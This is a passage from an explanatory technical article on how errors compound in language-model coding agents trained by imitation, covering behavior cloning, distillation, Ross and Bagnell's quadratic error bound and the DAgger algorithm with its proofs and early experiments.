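# Compounding errors in imitation-trained agents and on-policy distillation as a remedy

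## What imitation and distillation mean for an agent

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy recorded examples of skilled behavior. This avoids the often difficult step of writing down a score for good behavior. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that showing a robot how to grasp an object is simple, while designing a reward that produces the same grasp can be challenging. Researchers applied imitation learning to driving in the 1980s and to helicopter flight in the 2000s. Developers now apply it to language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Such an agent usually copies a stronger model, which language-model researchers call distillation.

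### A coding agent, turn by turn

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes whenever a date field is empty. A coding agent receives the report and access to the program's files. It searches for the code that reads dates and finds four matches. It opens one of the files, edits a function and runs the program's tests. Two tests fail, so it revises the edit and runs the tests again. They pass, and it submits its patch (the set of changed lines).

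Each command, together with any reasoning the agent writes before it, is an *action*. What the environment returns, such as a list of matches or a test log, is an *observation*. An action and the observation that follows it make one *turn*, so the episode above has seven turns.

The *state* is everything the agent acts on at a given turn. For a language-model agent that means the bug report and the whole exchange since. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), who train coding agents of this sort in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define it as

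$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the initial request, $a$ stands for actions and $o$ for observations. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Here the policy is the language model itself. Probabilities come into it because the model samples its output: on two runs with the same bug report, it may search for "date" the first time and "parse" the second.

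A *rollout*, or *trajectory*, is one complete attempt, from the request until the agent submits a patch or runs out of turns. Running the project's tests can then show whether the attempt succeeded. The *horizon*, written $T$ or $H$, is the number of steps in the task. Seven turns is a short horizon for this kind of bug-fixing. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the upper end at about 80.

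The definition of a step varies between papers. A language model writes its actions one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. If each token is a step and a turn takes a hundred tokens, an 80-turn rollout has a horizon of 8,000 steps. The *prefix* is the part of a rollout that already exists when the model chooses its next token or turn.

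The prefix and the state are usually the same, but some agents summarize or delete older parts of their transcript to save space. For these agents, the state is only what remains in the model's context. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a case in which rebuilding the full conversation afterwards restored information the agent had dropped, which produced the wrong probabilities for its actions.

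Copying an expert is difficult mostly because an agent's own output becomes part of its next state. If the coding agent edits the wrong function on its third turn, its fourth turn starts from a damaged program and a transcript in which it argued for that edit. Lauffer and colleagues show a real rollout in which a student model spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. An expert that finds the right file on its second turn never encounters a transcript like that.

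### Copying as supervised learning

*Behavior cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem: the input is a state the expert visited, and the correct answer is the action the expert took there. Had an expert produced the seven-turn episode above, it would supply seven such pairs. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the copying policy so as to minimize

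$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_e},\; a \sim \pi_e(\cdot \mid s)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the expert's policy and $d_{\pi_e}$ is the distribution of states the expert visits. The quantity in brackets is small when the copying policy gives the expert's action a high probability (about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9) and large when it gives that action a low probability (4.6 at a probability of 0.01). The formula contains no reward or test result, and the expert need not be good at the task. Foster and colleagues define the aim as coming as close as possible to the expert's performance, whatever it is.

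Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to adapt a language model, continues a model's training on selected texts by raising the probability of each token in them. When those texts are a stronger model's rollouts, fine-tuning is behavior cloning. The two look different only because one works on tokens and the other on actions, and the log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

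$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j})$$

Robotics and theory papers use the term *expert*, while papers on language models call the model being copied the *teacher* and the model that learns to copy it the *student*. The one technical adjustment is that the student has to read the environment's replies but should not learn to write them. Lauffer and colleagues therefore leave the test logs and file listings in the history and exclude them from the loss.

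In *SWE-smith* (2025), for example, Yang, Lieret and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, as the teacher. They ran it on 8,686 bugs planted in real Python projects, with a limit of 75 steps per attempt. Out of 17,906 attempts, 36% fixed the bug. They kept at most three successful attempts per bug, 5,016 in total, and fine-tuned the student on them. The student was Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, its success rate rose by 33.4 percentage points to 40.2%. The teacher, using the same software interface, reached 58.2%.

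Training the student only on rollouts that pass the tests goes slightly beyond pure cloning, because the selection adds a little information about success. The loss on each retained token stays the same.

Both models in that experiment are old by now, but the method is still used, and at a larger scale. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes fine-tuning on long teacher rollouts as the dominant way to teach open software-engineering agents their skills. A 32B student in *SWE-Lego* (2026) reached 52.6% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning alone, on 18,000 validated rollouts. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), a student from the same Qwen 2.5 Coder family as Yang and colleagues' reached 62.2%, using some 313,000 rollouts from a 480-billion-parameter teacher. The teachers differ too, so we can't credit the whole rise to extra data.

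### Text or probabilities

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run large models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who named the procedure in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, aimed to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into one small one. They trained the small network to reproduce the large one's full set of output probabilities, which they called soft targets, because these contain more information than its best guess alone. For example, a classifier that correctly recognizes a photograph of a BMW also gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between these two probabilities contains information about how the model generalizes.

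On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small network trained the normal way made 146. A small network also trained to match the large network's soft targets made 74. Another experiment removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After one correction to its bias against that digit, the small network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. During training, its only information about 3s came from the probability the large network assigned to that digit on images of other digits.

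A language model produces probabilities like these at every token, and *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), a paper on compressing translation systems, describes two ways of using them. In word-level distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word at each position in a sentence. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher translates the training sentences, and the student then learns from those translations by ordinary supervised training, as if they were the original data. According to *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, the two methods are also called *soft* and *hard* distillation, respectively.

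Suppose the teacher in the coding agent example is about to write its search term and gives "parse" a probability of 60%, "date" 30%, and all other options the remaining 10%. The rollout records only one choice, say "date". A student trained on the probabilities learns both main options and their weights from this one prefix, while a student trained only on the text learns that the teacher wrote "date".

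A student trained on text sampled from the teacher, rather than on the teacher's probabilities, loses nothing on average. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so both methods pursue the same objective. The estimate is noisy, though, because long rollouts rarely pass through the same prefix twice, and the student usually gets only one sample at each prefix instead of the whole distribution. Kim and Rush found that in German-to-English translation, the single translation chosen by their search procedure accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Training on single translations still worked well enough, and their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

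The choice between training on a teacher's text and matching its probabilities often depends on which of these the developer can access. Many commercial developers sell their models' text but withhold the full probabilities, which makes the model a *black-box teacher*. *SWE-Next* (2026), for example, fine-tuned 7B and 14B students on 3,700 selected rollouts from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, which required only the text. Matching probabilities directly also requires the teacher and student to share a token vocabulary, and models from different families often don't.

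### Whose states, and how much feedback

So far, the teacher has produced the prefixes, whether the student learns from text or from probabilities. Rollouts from the student as it currently stands are *on-policy* data, and rollouts from any other policy are *off-policy* data. Song and Zheng point out that the student's rollouts become outdated as training proceeds, and that having the teacher score them again updates the feedback but not the states.

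Off-policy data don't show a weak student how to recover from mistakes its teacher never made. If the student edits the wrong function, for example, the recordings contain no advice on what to do next, because the teacher never did so. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

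Reinforcement learning avoids this gap. The student attempts the task itself, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In coding, the score usually comes only at the end, when the tests pass or fail. An 80-turn attempt that went wrong on turn three scores zero, with no indication of where the mistake was. Thinking Machines estimate that such a score provides the same amount of information however long the attempt is, whereas feedback on each token provides information in proportion to the number of tokens. They compare reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won, and cloning to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach.

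*On-policy distillation* is like a coach grading each of the novice's own moves. The student produces the rollout, and the teacher gives a target or a score for every token the student wrote. The table extends one in Thinking Machines' article, and Li and colleagues divide the methods the same way.

| Method | Whose states | Feedback | What the coding student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Teacher's | Every token | The next token in the teacher's recorded rollout |
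| Reinforcement learning | Student's | One score per attempt | Whether the final patch passes the tests |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Every token | The teacher's probabilities at each point in the student's own rollout |

Dense feedback measures agreement with the teacher, a limitation that the table doesn't show. The teacher can assign high probability to every token in a passage that leads to a broken patch. Of the three methods, only reinforcement learning, in its basic form, has a score that depends on whether the bug is fixed.

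### Does the ability survive?

It is unclear whether imitation preserves a teacher's ability to carry out long tasks. The 18-point gap between student and teacher in *SWE-smith* does not settle this, because several different faults would produce the same gap. The student may have too few parameters to do what the teacher does, or 5,016 rollouts may be too few, in which case a larger student or more rollouts should help. Or the student may copy the teacher closely in situations the teacher encountered but fail in new ones that its own actions create, which more recordings of the teacher would not necessarily fix. A single success rate also combines short and long tasks, so an agent could lose most of its teacher's ability on long tasks and still score respectably on the short ones.

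Whether distillation preserves an agent's ability to do long tasks matters for policy. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for good strategies, and distillation can skip that search. If distillation preserves long-task ability, a developer with a modest training budget could obtain an agent it could not have trained from scratch. Rules that identify powerful models by their training computation could then miss that agent.

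## How a copied agent's errors multiply

Recordings of an expert let a developer measure how often a student errs in the situations the expert met, but not in those the student's own actions lead to. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, its total penalty over a task of $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the excess would be only $T\epsilon$.

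### From the first mistake to the bound

The theorem applies to any task in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In driving, for instance, a step might have a cost of 1 if the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. An error is any action that differs from the expert's, and $\epsilon_t$ is the probability that the student would make an error in the state the expert has reached at step $t$. The average of these probabilities over the task's $T$ steps is $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$.

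Suppose the student and the expert start the same task under identical conditions, including the same chance events. As long as the student makes the same choices as the expert, it passes through the same states and incurs the same costs. The probability that its first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, because until then the student has been in the same states as the expert.

After the first error, the student may be somewhere the expert never went. Its low error rate in training is no guide there, and it could go wrong at every remaining step. All we know is that no step costs more than 1. A first error at step $t$ therefore adds at most $T-t+1$ to the total, counting step $t$ itself. Multiplying each of these costs by its probability and adding them up gives

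$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_e) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_e$ the expert. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides, adds up the same terms in a different order, by bounding the probability at each step that the student has already erred.

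One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps that an error can spoil. The machine-learning researcher John Langford explained the square in this way in a blog post, *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*

The last inequality in the derivation is loose because it counts every error, even one on the final step, as if it affected the whole task. If the student is equally likely to err at every step, the sum in the middle comes to $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half of the bound. The sum reaches the full $T^2\epsilon$ only if all of the student's errors fall on the first step.

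### Two examples

Ross and Bagnell constructed that case with only three states. The expert moves from a start state to a safe state and stays there at no cost. It never enters the third state, a trap. The student makes the wrong move at the start with probability $\epsilon T$ and enters the trap, where it repeats a wrong action until the task ends. In the safe state, the student always acts correctly.

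With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the student goes wrong at the start in 10% of its runs and then incurs a cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps. The other 90% of its runs are flawless, so its expected cost is 10, which equals $T^2\epsilon$. On the expert's recordings, the student would still agree with the expert 99.9% of the time, because only one step in every hundred is in the start state.

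This example proves that no better bound exists if $\epsilon$ and $T$ are all we know. But a given student's expected cost need not quadruple when its task doubles in length. Over 200 steps, the student in the example would have an $\epsilon$ of 0.0005 and an expected cost of 20, twice as much as before. For the cost to quadruple, $\epsilon$ would have to stay at 0.001, which would require a different student that fails at the start 20% of the time.

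An older example, which Ross and colleagues credit to a 2006 work by Matti Kääriäinen, shows how errors grow within a single student. A program labels each item in a sequence 0 or 1, based on the item and the previous label. During training, the previous label is always correct, and the program errs with probability $\epsilon$. In use, the previous label is the program's own.

Sokolov works through a simplified version in which the correct label never changes and the program gets the first one right. At each later item, the program repeats its previous label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and switches with probability $\epsilon$. This is an excellent rule as long as the previous label is right. Once the label is wrong, the same rule makes the next one wrong too, with a probability of 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is 0.001. The probability of being wrong after $t$ such steps is $\tfrac12\left[1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\right]$,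 and summing it over $T$ steps gives the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives the figures in the third column.

| Steps ($T$) | Mistakes if errors stay independent ($T\epsilon$) | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Upper bound ($T^2\epsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
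| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 755 | 4,000 |

Doubling the sequence from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the same program's mistakes by 3.7, while doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies them by only 2.7. A reply under Langford's post gives an equivalent formula and explains that the growth slows because errors begin to cancel over long sequences, as a second switch restores the correct label. The total is near $\tfrac12\epsilon T^2$ for short sequences and approaches $T/2$ for long ones, which is the number of mistakes expected from random guessing.

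The quadratic growth here depends on the program reading its own output. Langford points out that if a separate predictor handles each label using only the original sequence, an average error rate of $\epsilon$ gives $T\epsilon$ mistakes in total. That design is an option for labeling a fixed sequence, but an agent can't use it because its actions change what it will see next.

### What "compounding" can mean

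People use "compounding errors" to describe several situations that call for different remedies, and they can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Suppose first that errors are independent and that any error ends the task. The success rate is then $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 90% at 100 steps, 82% at 200 and 37% at 1,000. The decline is exponential, but unlike in the quadratic case, one error doesn't make another more likely. Until it fails, the student visits only states that the expert also visits, so lowering its error rate on the expert's recordings is enough to improve its success rate.

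In Kääriäinen's example, by contrast, an error raises the rate of later errors. The coding agent that edits the wrong function is also more likely to err again, because its argument for the edit stays in its transcript. An expert could undo the edit in a single turn, so examples of how to recover might help the student.

Other errors cannot be undone. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file that the task requires, an expert who takes over on the next turn will fail as well. Teaching the agent to recover does not help here, so it has to avoid the mistake. Theorists measure the difference between a bad edit and a deleted file by *recoverability*, which is how much one wrong action worsens the outcome if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

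The quadratic bound covers both a student that keeps making things worse and one that has done permanent damage, because the proof assumes the maximum cost at every step after the first error, whatever the reason. A developer who saw the cost grow with the square of the horizon could not tell from that alone which of these faults the student had.

The bound also assumes that cost adds up step by step, but many agent tasks aren't scored that way. Foster and colleagues give a more general form in which the loss is at most about $R \cdot T\epsilon$, where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound is again $T^2\epsilon$. If the only reward is 1 for a patch that passes the tests, then $R = 1$, and the student's success rate can fall below the expert's by at most $T\epsilon$.

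For pass-or-fail tasks, then, the failure rate can't get much higher than it is when every error is fatal. At 100 steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that case gives a failure rate of 9.5%, and the upper limit is 10%. Unfamiliar states do harm by making fatal an error that the expert would have repaired, which can still lower the success rate a lot. But a success rate that drops quickly on longer tasks is not evidence of quadratic growth, and the drop alone doesn't show that one error makes others more likely.

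### A worst case, not a prediction

The theorem's bound is weak for a coding task of 80 turns, the upper limit in the earlier section's example. A student that departs from its teacher on 1% of turns could, in the worst case, lose 64 of the 80. At 1.25% the bound reaches 80, which is the whole task, so it is uninformative for higher error rates. Real students might do far better than the bound at the same error rate.

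One reason is that agents often recover from their mistakes. A car that drifts slightly to the left may still be on a stretch of road that the student handles well, and a coding agent that opens an irrelevant file can close it and continue. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a draft textbook, advises reading $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can propagate, rather than as the actual number of decisions. Suppose a student always returns to familiar states within five turns of an error. Each error then affects at most five turns instead of all that remain, and the worst case for the 80-turn task falls from 64 turns to about 4.

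The theorem's definition of an error also includes harmless differences from the expert's actions. If a teacher searches for "parse" and its student searches for "date", that is an error even when both searches find the right file. A teacher that samples its output would often choose different actions on a second run. An $\epsilon$ computed from exact agreement can therefore be high for a student that does the job well.

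A bound that uses only $\epsilon$ and $T$ does not account for other facts about the student and how it learned. Foster and colleagues prove that behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic growth under certain conditions on the student's policy class and training loss.

An agent can have low error on an expert's states and still drive badly. In the textbook's simple racing-game test, a linear predictor learned to steer from a person's screen images and steering angles. It still failed three or four times per lap. The predictor was good enough for the task, and its errors on held-out recordings were close to its training errors, so the failures can't be explained by the usual cause, memorized data. Adding more recordings didn't fix the problem, because a person who drives well supplies almost no images of the edge of the road. The test doesn't establish that the failures grew with the square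 of the distance, as they would in the worst case.

### Recovery, from road images to text

Engineers met this problem about two decades before Ross and Bagnell's proof. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van using images from a camera and a laser range finder. Pomerleau reports in *ALVINN* that the network learned from 1,200 simulated images of a road, seen from many positions and angles. It then drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

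Pomerleau wanted to replace the simulated images with real ones, taken while a person drove. He wrote that the network would need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. A careful driver doesn't provide examples of recovery. The simulated images had avoided this problem because their generator could place the vehicle anywhere, including in positions a careful driver would avoid.

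*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* addressed this by generating the missing training examples. For each camera image, software produced 14 more, shifted by up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to have strayed. The software also adjusted the driver's steering direction for each new image to bring the van back. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive on its own at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

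The same mismatch exists in text generation, where behavior cloning is called *teacher forcing*, as Sokolov notes. In training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use some of the preceding words may be its own mistakes. Bengio and colleagues (2015) and Ranzato and colleagues (2016) studied this problem, which researchers in the field call *exposure bias* because training exposes the model only to correct prefixes. Sokolov mentions, as a conjecture, that exposure bias explains why translation systems sometimes produce fluent text unrelated to the original.

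Pomerleau's remedy is hard to transfer to text or to a coding agent. He knew the camera's position relative to the ground, so he could use geometry to compute both the picture from a misplaced van and a reasonable steering correction. There is no comparable formula for the right command after a mistaken edit. A developer could damage a program on purpose, but someone would still have to work out what the agent should do next, and the damage might not resemble the agent's own mistakes.

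## How DAgger trains on the learner's own states

Behavior cloning provides no information about what a student will do after its first mistake, so the quadratic bound assumes the worst case. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues presented in 2011, collects this information. The student attempts the task, the expert labels each state the student reached with the action it would have taken there, and the student trains on those labels. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little added loss, the bound on the student's excess loss grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically.

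### The algorithm

DAgger starts with an empty dataset and an arbitrary student $\hat\pi_1$. Iteration $i$ then goes as follows:

1. Form a mixed policy, $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi_e + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step it takes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the student's action otherwise.
2. Run this policy on the task several times and record every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each recorded state.
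4. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to the pairs from all earlier iterations.
5. Train the next student, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last iteration, the developer keeps the student that did best in validation runs. The student's actions help determine which states enter the dataset but never serve as training labels.

Ross and colleagues usually set $\beta$ to 1 in the first iteration, which makes that iteration plain behavior cloning. In the simplest version, $\beta$ is 0 in every later iteration. It can also shrink gradually, for example by half each iteration. An early student makes many mistakes, and unless the expert chooses some of the actions, it may fill the dataset with states that a better student would never visit.

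Too much help from the expert defeats the purpose of training on the student's own states. With $\beta = 0.1$, the student makes every choice in only 0.02% of 80-turn runs, so nearly all the recorded runs include some of the expert's choices. The guarantee requires the average $\beta$ to approach zero as the number of iterations grows.

Unlike two earlier methods that also trained on the learner's states, DAgger produces a single policy. Forward training fits a separate policy for each time step, in order, so an 80-step task needs 80 policies. SMILe builds up a collection of policies and picks one at random at each step, even though some are worse than others.

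### Two iterations with the coding agent

In the first iteration, the teacher fixes the crash on empty date fields in the seven turns described earlier. This gives seven training pairs, and the first trained student learns from them.

In the second iteration $\beta$ is 0 and the student works alone. It searches, opens a file and edits the wrong function on its third turn. The tests fail, it edits the same function again, and it gives up after ten turns. The teacher then reads the transcript as it stood before each turn and writes the command it would have issued. For turn three it writes an edit to the right function, and for turn four it writes a command to undo the bad edit.

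DAgger records the teacher's advice but executes the student's own fourth action, so the fifth state still contains the bad edit, and the teacher has to answer again from there. The ten answers bring the dataset to 17 pairs, and the next student trains on all of them. The dataset now includes an example of undoing a bad edit, as well as the original examples of a clean fix. If the next student undoes the edit and then makes a new kind of mistake, the third iteration will collect advice on that.

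### The price of one mistake

The guarantee assumes that the student's average rate of disagreement with the expert, $\epsilon$, is low in the states the student itself visits. In the quadratic bound, $\epsilon$ was the rate in the states the expert visits.

We also need recoverability, the cost of one wrong action when the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues write it as $u$, later papers often write $\mu$, and the theorem uses its largest value:

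$$u = \max_{s,a}\big[\,Q^{\pi_e}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_e}(s,\pi_e(s))\,\big]$$

Here $Q^{\pi_e}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert finish the task. The maximum covers the states the student can reach. The theorem is then

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + uT\epsilon$$

To prove it, let $J_t$ be the expected cost when the student controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. $J_T$ is the student's cost and $J_0$ is the expert's. We can get from one to the other by handing over control one step earlier at a time, so the total difference is the sum of $T$ small ones:

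$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_e) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\,(J_t - J_{t-1})$$

The two arrangements in each difference vary only at step $t$, where the student acts in the first and the expert acts in the second. The student controls every earlier step in both, so both reach step $t$ with the same distribution of states, and the expert controls every later step. If the student and the expert would choose the same action at step $t$, the expected costs are equal. If not, the student's choice adds at most $u$. They disagree with probability $\epsilon_t$, so the difference is at most $u\epsilon_t$, and the $T$ differences sum to at most $uT\epsilon$.

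With $u = 5$, a student that errs on 1% of turns in an 80-turn task loses at most 4 turns more than the expert. This matches the earlier example of a student that always recovers within five turns, but here only the expert has to be able to recover. A student that cannot recover has a higher $\epsilon$, because $\epsilon$ now includes the states that follow its mistakes. A 1% error rate is therefore harder to achieve on the student's own states than on the expert's recordings.

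For a task scored as pass or fail, $u$ is the largest drop in the teacher's chance of success after one wrong action. If no wrong action lowers that chance by more than 2 percentage points, the same student's success rate is at most 1.6 points below the teacher's. The corresponding limit for cloning is 80 points.

### What "no regret" means

The theorem doesn't give a method for finding a student with a low error rate on the states it visits. The problem is circular because retraining the student on those states changes which states it visits.

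Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by using online learning, the theory of repeated decisions under conditions that may change each time. In each round, a learner commits to a policy, sees the loss every policy would have had in that round, and may then switch policies. In DAgger, a policy's loss in round $i$, written $\ell_i(\pi)$, measures its disagreement with the expert on the states collected in that round. With $\beta = 0$, these are the states student $i$ reached by itself.

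*Regret* is the average loss of the policies the learner chose, minus the average loss of the best single policy it could have used throughout:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) - \ell_i(\pi^\dagger)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi^\dagger$ is the best single policy in hindsight from the class of policies the learner can represent, such as all settings of one neural network's parameters. A method is *no-regret* if its regret goes to zero or below as the number of rounds $N$ grows.

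Suppose four successive students disagree with the expert on 20%, 8%, 5% and 3% of the states they visit, an average of 9%. The best fixed policy in hindsight would have averaged 4% on the same four sets of states, so the regret is 5 percentage points. Each student's error is measured on its own states, and at least one student's error must be no higher than the average. As the number of rounds grows, the regret approaches zero, so in the limit the best student's error on its own states is no higher than the fixed policy's error on all the collected states. Substituting that error for $\epsilon$ in the theorem completes the guarantee.

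Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method called Follow-the-Leader. The no-regret proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped roughly like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss generally isn't convex in its parameters, so the proof doesn't cover language models.

The guarantee also applies to the best student in the sequence, not necessarily the last, so the algorithm ends with validation. The number of iterations the algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to $uT$ if each iteration has unlimited data, but the basic proof requires a number that grows with $(uT)^2$ if each iteration has only a few runs.

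### Three experiments from 2011

Ross and colleagues needed far fewer iterations in practice. Their first test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. As in the textbook's racing-game test, a linear predictor copied a person's steering from screen images, here shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each iteration added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images.

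Behavior cloning again did not improve with more laps. SMILe still fell off about twice per lap after 20 iterations. DAgger almost never fell off after 5 iterations, and after 15 it had a policy that never fell off. At five steering decisions per second, 15 laps take a person about 50 minutes to label.

The second test was Super Mario Bros., scored by the average distance Mario covered before dying, running out of time or finishing a stage. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner had only features of the last few screens and of its recent actions. Under the cloned policy, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well in advance, so the recordings contained no examples of Mario standing next to one.

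The agent trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck, and covered 2,980 units when $\beta$ dropped to 0 after the first iteration. It covered 3,030 units when $\beta$ was halved each iteration instead. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario in the early runs, so the data contained fewer copies of the same stuck position. The agent improved clearly more slowly when $\beta$ was multiplied by 0.9 each iteration, a schedule under which the expert would still have been choosing about 14% of the actions in the twentieth iteration.

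The third test was handwriting recognition on about 6,600 words. The program identified each letter from its image and the program's own guess at the previous letter. A version that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, less than half of DAgger's gain, which brought accuracy to 85.5%. The previous guess is only a small part of the input, so a wrong guess has a limited effect. SEARN, an earlier method, did about as well as DAgger here with its best settings, though it did worse on Mario.

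All of these learners were linear. The tests show that DAgger helps a simple learner that cannot match its expert exactly, but they do not show how much it helps a large network that can match its expert almost exactly.

### When the guarantee weakens

How useful the bound is depends on $u$. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) informally describes $u$ as the number of steps an expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake, and illustrates it with two small problems. In the first, the learner can enter a state missing from the demonstrations and keep making errors there, but the expert would leave in a single move, so $u$ is 1. In the second, a single mistake sends the learner over a cliff with no way back, so $u$ is about $T$ and the bound $uT\epsilon$ is $T^2\epsilon$ again.

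Swamy and colleagues prove that in some tasks with irreversible mistakes, a fixed error rate produces quadratic growth even when the learner can query the expert in every state. To keep the growth linear, the error rate would have to fall in inverse proportion to the horizon. A coding agent moving from 80-turn to 800-turn tasks would need to make irreversible mistakes a tenth as often per turn.

Still, $u$ depends on the worst action available, while the sum in the proof includes only the mistakes the student makes. An agent with permission to delete the project's only copy of a file can perform well if it almost never deletes one.

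When mistakes are easy to repair, interaction can reduce the number of runs a student needs. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues prove this for tasks with a finite number of states in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021). After $N$ runs with an expert available, the excess cost is at most about $u|S|T/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With $N$ recordings and no interaction, it can be as high as $|S|T^2/N$. These formulas assume that the student learns each state separately. Foster and colleagues show that the advantage of interaction can disappear when one policy with shared parameters covers all steps.

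The second condition is that some policy in the class agrees with the expert on the learner's states. If even the best policy disagrees on 5% of them, the guaranteed bound on the disagreement rate can't fall below 5%, no matter how many iterations follow. The Mario learner may have faced such a limit, since it didn't have access to all the information the planner had.

A student that can't do a task can appear to fail from compounding errors. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) describes two animal-tracking tasks in which a cloned model never succeeded. The researchers collected 50 runs per task, in which the model chose 90% of the actions and a program with access to the right answers chose the rest. They retrained the model on the corrections, and it then failed all 60 test attempts. They conclude that the tasks were too hard for it and that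 unfamiliar states weren't the cause. That is plausible, but the experiment seems to have had only one round of correction, which makes it a weak test of DAgger because the method relies on repeated rounds.

A poorly chosen training loss can also make good expert advice useless. In a toy example from Swamy and colleagues, a drone learns to fly through a forest by imitating an expert that passes trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that matches the expert's average action flies straight into the first tree. DAgger collects more advice near the tree, but the learner still averages left and right and flies straight ahead.

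The third condition is an expert who can label all those states, which is difficult for people. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out that a human labeler has to supply quick control inputs without feeling their effect. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), mixing in the expert's actions also makes corrections harder to give, because constant switching between the robot's actions and the person's makes the system oscillate.

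Several variants reduce this burden. In HG-DAgger, the person watches, takes control when the robot gets into trouble and hands it back once the robot is safe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help in states that are unfamiliar or where it is likely to fail. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that lets the robot finish its run and then asks the expert about selected states in one batch. A language-model teacher can likewise label a transcript afterwards without tiring, though every label takes computation.

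### AggreVaTe and the consequences of an action

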